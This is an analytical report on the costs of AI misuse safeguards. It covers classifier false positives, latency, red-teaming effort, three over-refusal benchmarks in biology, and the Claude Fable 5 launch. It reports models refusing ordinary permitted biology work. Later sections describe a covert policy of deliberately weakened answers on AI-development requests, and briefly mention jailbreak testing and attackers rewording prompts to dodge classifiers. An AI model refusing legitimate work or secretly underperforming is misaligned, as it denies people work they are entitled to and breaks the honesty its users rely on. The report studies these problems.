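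Kramár and colleagues measured how much more often cybersecurity specialists are wrongly flagged than ordinary users. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, and 11.5% of longer, harmless security conversations. The gap persisted with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts, 14.1% of the short security questions, and 19.7% of the longer conversations.

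The gap is partly deliberate. To set the probe's threshold, the researchers gave each kind of error a weight: 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security requests. They accepted some mistaken flags on security requests but wanted almost none on ordinary ones. If ordinary requests are 25 times as common as harmless security requests, these weights treat every mistaken flag equally, so they aren't necessarily unfair to security workers. But minimising the total number of mistaken flags still allows most of them to fall on the same few people.

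This matters for a precautionary designation because the specialists who are wrongly refused often do work that would protect others, like the virologist at the vaccine company. A developer that weighs a 0.05% refusal rate against a possible catastrophe will find the rate negligible. It should also consider how a rate of perhaps 5% or 10% would affect the few thousand researchers who need the model most.

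### Delay

The delay a safeguard adds depends more on when it runs than on how much computing it uses. A check that runs alongside the model can add no delay even if it uses a lot of computing, but any check the model has to stop for, however small, slows every answer.

Anthropic's researchers gave up some accuracy to avoid delay. Sharma and colleagues found that an output classifier performed better when it generated a word as its output than when it scored each token. They still chose token-by-token scoring because it made it simpler to stream the answer to users as the model writes it.

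The overhead figures in Anthropic's papers are for computing, so measurements of delay have to come from other systems, mostly research prototypes. *SentGuard* (2026) compared three ways of scheduling a check that takes 36 milliseconds:

- Checking once, when the answer is complete, adds only 36 milliseconds but gives no protection until then.
- Pausing for a check after each of 16 chunks of text adds 576 milliseconds.
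- Checking each chunk while the model writes the next one adds about 103 milliseconds, even with a model that writes slightly faster than the guard can check.

Probes reduce the delay further, as they reduce computing. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while a probe that used the main model's activations added about 4 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming guards, fast enough to keep up with both language models used in the timing comparison. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system built for commercial use that aimed to complete 90% of its checks in under 100 milliseconds, so that users would not notice them. It completed 90% within about 60 milliseconds, not counting network delay.

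*ADTGuard* (2026) reports that, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a guard delayed the first token by about 24 milliseconds, which is too little to notice. It slowed the whole answer by about 12%, so that 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3. Someone reading along would hardly care, since the text still appears much faster than people read. But a programmer waiting for a coding agent would lose about seven minutes for every hour the agent spends generating text.

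All of these delays affect unflagged requests. A flagged request can take much longer, as users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have found since July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, much as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a slower model examines it. If that model finds nothing wrong, the answer continues.

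Either a single suspicious request or an account's recent history can trigger these additional checks. According to an OpenAI help page, an account that has sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that automated systems flag as risky may face the checks on every request to Sol and Terra, including requests about neither subject. The checks are temporary but have no fixed duration, and more flagged requests can extend them. Reporting a mistake does not immediately lift them. When the option appears, a user who doesn't want to wait can retry with Luna, a faster and less capable model exempt from the checks.

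This gives people a message and a choice between a slow answer and a weaker one, whereas OpenAI rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex users silently. But the delays can again apply to a whole account, even though OpenAI planned in February to move towards checking single requests. A security researcher who spends the morning on legitimate but suspicious-looking work may wait longer for help with an email in the afternoon. OpenAI does not say how long the checks take or how many accounts they affect.

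OpenAI also says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can hinder harmless users. "Potentially harmful" activity includes both attacks and permitted work that resembles them, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase is over-refusal. The company called the safeguards a deliberately conservative start that it would refine with experience. It kept the same safeguards when it released new versions of Sol and Luna in August.

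### Costs outside the compute figure

The 1% overhead covers running the classifiers but not the work of building, testing and updating them.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and credits about half of them with work on infrastructure or monitoring. It doesn't say how much of their time the project took, but engineers and researchers at leading AI companies are expensive. Faults in the infrastructure can also make the classifiers ineffective. During the test of the 2025 prototype, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that faults like this can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, so the whole system needs testing.

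Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, takes the most visible effort. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the 2025 prototype, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Experienced participants spent about 3,700 more hours on a public demonstration the following month. Anthropic awarded $55,000 to the four who got through every level, one of whom had found a jailbreak that worked on all the questions. With the 1,736 hours spent on the final system of 2026, the total is about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person, not counting tests of the systems in between. The payouts for the two 2025 exercises average about $18 an hour, but most participants received little or nothing, so they bore part of the cost of testing, which isn't recorded in any accounts.

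OpenAI has automated much of this work, and overhead percentages don't include the computing it used either. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and OpenAI counts the hours in units of one common type, the A100. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about a million dollars. Four outside organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed what they found before the launch.

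Safeguards need more work even after these fixes. The UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks of this general kind in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

New models bring more work, especially for developers who use probes. Probes can be nearly free to run, but a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. This training is sometimes expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long inputs in the training data made training 22 times more expensive. To avoid this, they had to design a probe that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

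Most of these costs are fixed: they hardly depend on how many people use the model. Suppose staff, testing and retraining cost a developer $10 million a year (again an invented figure). At 10 million exchanges a day, that is about 0.27 cents per exchange. A developer with a hundredth of the traffic would pay about 27 cents per exchange, which could easily exceed what it earns from one.

The cost of a precautionary designation therefore depends on whose model it is. Anthropic and OpenAI already have the teams and tools, so designating one more model on weak evidence mainly means training new probes and repeating the tests. A small company whose model a government designates would have to build all of this from scratch or buy it, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to its costs.

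## Three tests of how often models refuse legitimate biology

Anthropic's average refusal rate of 0.05% is a poor guide to how often its models refuse biologists. In 2026, three teams outside the large AI companies each built a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts for comparing models, to measure how often models refuse legitimate biology. Their results look contradictory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, refused at most about 2% of the harmless questions in one benchmark and 58% in another.

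### The same task with a different target

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on the computer work behind protein engineering, such as predicting a protein's structure, designing enzymes and writing analysis scripts. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and only the protein changes within a set. The benign version uses a human protein from a database of drug targets. The borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls.

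The team at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence generated these prompts from templates and assigned the risk levels by fixed rules. No expert judged whether a model would be right to refuse a given prompt. Each model received every prompt five times. Three AI systems labelled the answers by majority vote, and none of them graded models from its own company.

The team also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse. These ask for practical help in making something more harmful and give no protective purpose. The table shows the share of prompts in each group that each of seven models refused.

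| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Should be refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
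| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Across all 19 models, refusal rates on the 141 prompts ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone who equated refusal with safety would rank Kimi K2.6 first. But it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones, so its refusals had little to do with risk. Weidener and colleagues therefore prefer a statistic from medical testing called Youden's J:

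J = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused)

J is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, and 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.038.

A rising refusal rate can mislead, as Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 75% of prompts overall and Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%, but both refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 consistently refused were benign. J fell from 0.671 to 0.234. The next version, Opus 4.8, refused 57% of the benign prompts on the live leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*.

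J gives equal weight to a percentage point of benign prompts refused and a percentage point of dual-use prompts let through. Someone who thinks one missed weapon outweighs thousands of mistaken refusals will reject that weighting. But even they would find Opus 4.7 no better than Opus 4.5 on these dual-use prompts, because its extra refusals added no protection that the test could detect.

### What a good policy would do with one set

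A more serious problem is that J rewards a model for refusing every dual-use prompt, including prompts for protective work. In one of the 47 sets, the task is to provide a protein that binds tightly to a target, with a protocol for designing it and checking that it binds to nothing else. The benign target is EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs attack. The borderline target comes from the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use target is enterotoxin A, a poison that the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* produces.

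A protein that sticks to a toxin is useful mainly for detecting or neutralising it, so a good refusal policy would allow all three requests. It would block requests to make the enterotoxin itself more stable or potent. If the purpose of a request about the toxin was unclear, the policy could require users to verify their credentials before they get the details. Refusing the toxin version outright withholds little if the model answers the EGFR version, because that answer explains much of the same method.

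The four Claude models in the test, by contrast, refused every dual-use prompt and every borderline prompt except some about writing scripts. Under J, their refusal to help neutralise the enterotoxin counts as a success. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to review the borderline prompts to separate justified refusals from over-refusal. The dual-use prompts would need the same review.

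The leaderboard avoids this problem by using the 15 should-refuse prompts in place of the dual-use ones. On that version of J, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922. It rarely refused anything in the matched sets but refused nearly all the overtly harmful requests, which is close to the policy described above. However, 64% of its responses to dual-use prompts were only partial answers. The 15 prompts are also blatant, so a high score shows that a model recognises open requests for harm, but attackers would probably disguise theirs.

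### Short questions that most models answer

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found far less over-refusal in *BioTIER*. For their team at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 15 specialists with PhDs wrote prompts by hand, and the team kept the 542 that reviewers agreed on after three rounds. The team thought models should refuse 398 of these for the general public and answer the other 144 for anyone. Between April and July 2026, it tested 52 models from ten developers, giving each model every prompt ten times. Three small AI models judged whether each answer contained the substance of what was requested.

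Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7, at 78.7%. (SecureBio gives the lowest score as 75% in its summary.) In November, the AI company Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that 13 models answered between 97.2% and 100% of the harmless prompts.

The models differed much more on the 398 prompts they were supposed to refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. The models that refused these prompts most often also refused harmless prompts most often, but stricter safeguards do not always increase refusals of harmless prompts. When SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, the model refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% in May, and still answered nearly all the harmless ones.

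Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 concern subjects close to dangerous knowledge, such as how pathogens evolve or the history of bioweapons programmes. The other 84 cover ordinary biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 and 10 of the 84, while Claude Opus 4.7 consistently refused 21 and 7. Most of the mistaken refusals were therefore on subjects close to dangerous knowledge, and SecureBio concludes that defining the boundary more clearly could remove much of the problem. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused about one in eight of the ordinary biology prompts, and a clearer boundary around pathogens might not fix those refusals.

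Much of the professional work that a safeguard could disrupt is not among the 144 prompts. SecureBio decided that models should refuse questions about isolating viruses from bat droppings, and about an experiment in which a repeatedly transferred virus had grown weaker, though it recommends that verified scientists get answers. The question from the virologist who wants to grow a vaccine virus more efficiently would probably fall into this group too. If a model refused to answer her, BioTIER would count the refusal as correct, even if she had no way to get verified.

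### Research tasks for agents

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents that open files, run software and work through a task in several steps. The research team, from the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, had 14 specialists write 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 red-team tasks that conceal a danger. One routine task asks the agent to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One red-team task asks for advice on producing an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that it is toxic only by analysing the attached sequence file.

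The team ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects a model to files and tools) three times on every task. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks, which contained concealed threats. Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

That last result depends partly on how the team wrote the tasks. Routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the writers of the red-team tasks avoided obvious warning signs and hid the danger in the data. A filter that checks only a request's wording would do badly on these tasks. The result is good evidence that current safeguards respond more to wording than to biology. It doesn't show that they stop more legitimate work than dangerous work in everyday use, where many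 dangerous requests may be less well disguised.

The team also takes the close correlation between the two refusal rates (0.91, where 1 is perfect) as a sign that wording triggers both. This is weaker evidence, because a stricter model would refuse more of both kinds of task whatever its reasons.

The team also doesn't regard every refusal of a routine task as a mistake. The tasks come from published work, so a model that refuses them is stricter than the journals were, and its developer might have good reasons for that. The 74% therefore measures strictness, some of which may be justified.

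The benchmark's makers also have a stake in the result. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the benchmark, who called his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". According to LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity*, the company offers safety testing and automated identity checks to AI developers, so it may profit if those developers lose faith in simple filters. SecureBio received money from several AI firms to offset BioTIER's costs, but says its funders had no part in the design or analysis. These are reasons to look closely at which tasks each team chose, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

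### Why the results differ

Models refused about 0% to 24% of legitimate prompts on BioTIER, 0% to 92% of benign prompts on RefusalBench, and 7% to 74% of routine tasks on BioSecBench-Refusal. Much of the difference between benchmarks probably comes from how specialised their prompts are. A typical harmless prompt in BioTIER is a question you could answer from a textbook, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. The prompts in the other two benchmarks are for work that a scientist might be paid to do.

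BioTIER's results support this explanation for the Claude models. BioTIER includes six harmless questions about protein engineering, the subject of RefusalBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused three of them and Claude Opus 4.7 refused two. Both shares are well above the models' averages for harmless prompts. Six questions are too few to measure a refusal rate, but these results suggest the two benchmarks' findings would differ less if they covered the same subjects.

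Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain, because a model that refuses harmless prompts about human proteins should also refuse dangerous ones about pathogens. It refused 91.5% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench, but in BioTIER it answered nearly all the harmless prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. The two teams may have accessed the model through different services, and Weidener and colleagues count a block by an intermediary's content filter as a refusal by the model.

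Agents also have more opportunities to fail. A 2% refusal rate may barely restrict a chatbot answering single questions, but an agent that needs 20 steps to finish an analysis, with an independent 2% chance of refusal at each step, would complete only about 67% of its analyses. Real steps are not independent, since a task that sets off a filter once is likely to do so again, but a low refusal rate for single questions can still mean a high failure rate for whole projects.

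Many of these refusals come from a classifier, not from the model itself. In Wintermute and colleagues' main test, the provider's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused only 4% on its own. RefusalBench suggests the same about Anthropic's models. Nearly all their refusals cited safety policy, and their overall refusal rates hardly changed when the researchers altered the models' general instructions. On a subset of 12 benign prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals rose from 42% to 62% when it was told that its user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. So a virologist may not get fewer refusals by stating her credentials in the conversation.

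The distinction matters because a developer can adjust a classifier quickly, without retraining the model. In May, BioTIER found that none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but when it retested the model in July, almost all of them did. A benchmark score therefore describes a model and its filters on a particular date, and it can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

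Some models can do better by reasoning about the request. LatchBio later tested xAI's Grok 4.6 and found that it answered more than half of the routine tasks and refused more than half of the red-team ones. No other model LatchBio had tested did both. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It helped to neutralise toxins but declined to redesign them, as a good policy would with the enterotoxin. Those rates still allow many mistakes of both kinds, but the result weakens the argument that preventing biological misuse requires blocking everything that mentions a toxin.

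Finally, the three teams disagree about what counts as legitimate. Designing a protein that binds to a cobra toxin is routine work in BioSecBench-Refusal. Designing one that binds to a bacterial toxin falls in RefusalBench's dual-use level, where a refusal raises the main version of J. A model that refused both requests would score worse on the first benchmark and better on the second for nearly the same decision. Developers have no common standard for resolving this disagreement. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

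### What the scores leave out

None of the three teams sampled its prompts from biologists' real requests. RefusalBench covers only computational protein work, and the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal often contain words that trigger filters. GPT-5.5's 58% refusal rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of biologists' requests it refuses. Estimating that share would require usage records, which the developers hold.

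The benchmarks also give every refusal the same weight, although a student who cannot get an answer about antibodies can look it up in a few minutes, while a company whose agent stops halfway through designing a treatment may lose days or abandon the idea. Marshall and colleagues leave the real-world harm to scientific users for future work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise notes that a high refusal rate on dangerous prompts does not address the harm of refusing legitimate ones. To estimate that harm, researchers would have to track what people did after a refusal and what became of their projects.

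Many scientists who are refused would presumably try another model. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, refused none of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. A scientist who switches loses some time and may get a worse answer. But switching is not always possible. Her employer may have approved only one provider, or her agent may stop when nobody is watching to restart it on another model.

Attackers can switch models too. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse, although the team did not check whether the answers were correct. If other models are nearly as good as the stricter one, a refusal hardly hinders the virologist or the attacker. If the stricter model is much better, a refusal hinders both of them more.

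## Claude Fable 5: a launch with almost all biology blocked

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public, with almost all biology blocked. A classifier passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic said its safeguards, which also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, triggered in under 5% of sessions. It conceded that they were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. The same day, it gave a small group of vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. It also began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on both models.

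Until then, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. The company said it went further because it worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein software did, without being trained for the task. Anthropic argued that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

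This evidence was indirect because, as Anthropic noted, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this context. The company wrote only that it was "no longer certain" the narrow block was enough. OpenAI had used similar reasoning to decide whether to switch on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas Anthropic used it to decide how much its safeguards should block. By August, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable anywhere else.

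### What users ran into

Journalists soon found that the classifier blocked questions from school biology. According to the news site Silicon Canals, in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, Fable 5 passed "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the classifier fired on practically the first message of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Silicon Canals is not a careful source, since it misquotes Anthropic's 5% figure as "more than 95%" of sessions.

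But professional testers found much the same. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Biologists faced a far higher rate than the average of under 5% of sessions, as they had with Anthropic's earlier 0.05% figure.

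The safeguards drew criticism from inside Anthropic too. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, calling the release exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The safety margin

Many of these blocks were deliberate. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer sets a classifier to block so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic illustrated this in August with a diagram that orders biology requests by danger, from clearly harmless on the left, through very likely harmless and dual-use, to clearly harmful on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary somewhere along this range.

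Classifiers make mistakes, and attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so blocking only from the point where dual-use requests begin would let some dangerous work through. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by also blocking requests that fall short of that point and are very likely harmless. At launch, this margin included most of everyday biology.

Raising the classifier's threshold would have blocked fewer harmless requests but let through more attacks. Anthropic instead chose to make the classifier more accurate, so that it needed a smaller margin. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use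 research.

In Anthropic's tests, the update announced on August 7 reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The update let Fable 5 help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch added no protection. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests each version missed, so outsiders cannot check whether the new classifier catches as many.

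The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These requests are dual-use, so they fall on the blocked side of the boundary however small the safety margin becomes.

Anthropic's statistics can hide this, because the company counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the classifier to cover that kind of request. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that biology had one of the lowest false-positive rates in September, but also advises against using the model for professional biology. These statements can both be true, because blocking the virologist's harmless question about her vaccine doesn't count as a false positive.

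### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept sending life-science research to its Opus models, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic wrote in the model's safety report that it had widened its safety margin in cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 was more capable there. Users still got fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch because the classifiers had improved. A developer that widens the margin whenever a model becomes more dangerous has to keep improving its classifiers to prevent mistaken blocks from increasing.

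Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and considered the safeguards equally robust. Combined with the August reduction, this would leave about 9 biology blocks for every 100 at Fable 5's launch. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two reductions on different models and presumably on different traffic. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical organisations to a verification programme to apply for Mythos.

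### What a fallback costs

A user whose request goes to a weaker fallback model still gets an answer, so she loses only what the stronger model's answer would have added, plus whatever she loses from the interruption. For a student who asks what mitochondria do, the fallback's answer is almost as useful, because the weaker model can explain that too.

The difference can also be small for much harder questions. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.2%, the second highest of any model. The score fell to 55.6%, which ranked 94th, when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

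Anthropic's own apps switch blocked requests to Opus by default, but businesses that connect to the model through its programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns no answer, and the user loses the full value an answer would have had.

The gap can be large in protein design. Mythos 5, which has Fable 5's capabilities without some of its restrictions, matched or beat skilled human operators in Anthropic's tests. In one study, nine of the 14 target proteins yielded strong candidates for drug design. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. In September, the company had outside laboratories test protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) designed by Mythos 5.1. Nearly half worked, compared with 10% to 15% for the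 field as a whole, according to Anthropic.

Suppose a laboratory needs ten working binders. It has to test about 20 designs if half of a model's designs work, and about 33 if 30% of the fallback's do (an invented figure). The block therefore adds about 13 tests and the time they take. That could be a serious loss for a small company, but it is much less than the value of the ten binders.

The gap also changes with each release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on a test of designing new binders within 24 hours. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%. The newest Opus model is therefore 2.5 points behind the newest Mythos and 3.5 points ahead of the previous one. But blocked biology requests go to the older Opus 5, which isn't on the list. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 does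 not pass biology questions to another model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

Anthropic could reduce the burden on biologists by falling back to Opus 5.5, but attackers would then get the better model too. Blocks on school biology involve no such trade-off because they protect nobody, though each one inconveniences the user only a little.

Switching to Opus also interrupts the user's work. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the safeguards sometimes switched models partway through a task. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

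Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business presumably gains when customers spread their work over several models, but his account fits the other complaints.

### Was the alternative a delay?

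Anthropic claimed that the alternative to a broad block was to hold the model back for weeks or months, and the dates are consistent with this. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, although a government order made Fable 5 unavailable for more than two weeks of that time.

Compared with such a delay, the broad block left biologists almost no worse off, because without Fable 5 they would have used Opus 4.8, which answered their blocked requests.

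It is less clear that Anthropic had only these two options. It had been giving selected partners access to an earlier Mythos model since April, and had spent months improving its safeguards for a general release. The company says that classifiers take time to tune and to test against jailbreaks. That is a good reason to block questions about virus assembly, but a weaker one to block questions about mitochondria. Still, attackers try to disguise harmful requests as exempt ones, so even an obvious exemption needs testing. Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to wait, since it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, as Goldman reports.

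The threat of delay does not explain why professional biology was still blocked five months later. Anthropic now defends that restriction by citing the danger of dual-use work, so it should be compared with a narrower block or with access for vetted scientists. Biologists can reasonably object that they gave up the strongest model so that others could have it early, and that most of them still don't have it. The disease modeller's complaint suggests that the loss went beyond questions about pathogens. If the classifier fires on the first message because of a project's files, a researcher loses the better model for ordinary programming too.

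### The hantavirus report

A more serious charge is that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* makes this claim, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, but doesn't say which model the researchers used, how many people were affected or whether the work suffered.

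Fable 5 can hardly have been responsible for much of this. It came out on June 9, and CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that Anthropic took it down within days and began restoring access only on July 1. By then the CDC had ended its response, on June 24, nearly two months after the outbreak on a cruise ship began, according to AJMC's *CDC Officially Ends Hantavirus Response as Outbreak Risk Recedes* (2026).

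It is also unclear what access CDC staff had to Claude. After President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, the health department, which includes the CDC, told employees they could no longer use Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. A federal judge later blocked the government's restrictions, so staff may have regained access.

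Earlier models did block similar questions. In the Hacker News post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell reported that Opus 4.7 paused a chat when asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Another user got the same result, and a third said that Sonnet 4.6 stopped an attempt to model the spread of the disease. One commenter objected that scientists discuss vaccine design openly in published papers. Another replied that nobody can reliably tell an amateur disease researcher from a bioterrorist without an interview. These posts make the CDC story plausible, but they don't show that a classifier slowed the response, and the story should not count as a cost of the Fable 5 block.

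### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic told users when the biology classifier had stopped them, but it designed another restriction to be invisible to them. When the system detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety report and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

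Researchers and developers protested within hours of the launch. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, telling Goldman "we made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in AI, for example by using Claude to optimise their own chips, and that it did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work.

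Hidden weakening can harm research in a way an open refusal does not. Suppose a scientist has a model write the training code for ten versions of a program that predicts how tumours respond to drugs. The safeguard misclassifies one request as forbidden work and weakens the code. That version performs badly, so she abandons the idea and perhaps publishes the negative result. If she had seen a notice, she could have repeated the experiment with another model. Without the notice, she can't tell which result is wrong, and once she learns the policy exists, she has reason to doubt all ten.

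The 0.03% estimate therefore understates the harm, because users also have less reason to trust the answers that weren't weakened. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared that the limits would affect medicine, and imagined Claude becoming "a bit dumb" when someone needed help with the AI side of Alzheimer's research. It is unknown whether the classifier ever affected such work, and users would have had no way to find out.

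Hiding a restriction has one advantage. If attackers can see a notice, they can learn what sets off the classifier and reword their requests until the notice stops appearing. But Anthropic showed notices for biology from the first day, even though it feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons. It is hard to see why AI development needed more secrecy than biology.

Even a visible restriction can go unnoticed when software is using the model. Claude Code recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. A laboratory that runs thousands of automated requests could easily mix the two models' answers and attribute all of them to Fable 5. To protect research results, a provider has to attach a machine-readable notice of the switch to each answer.

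## Security defenders who were refused help

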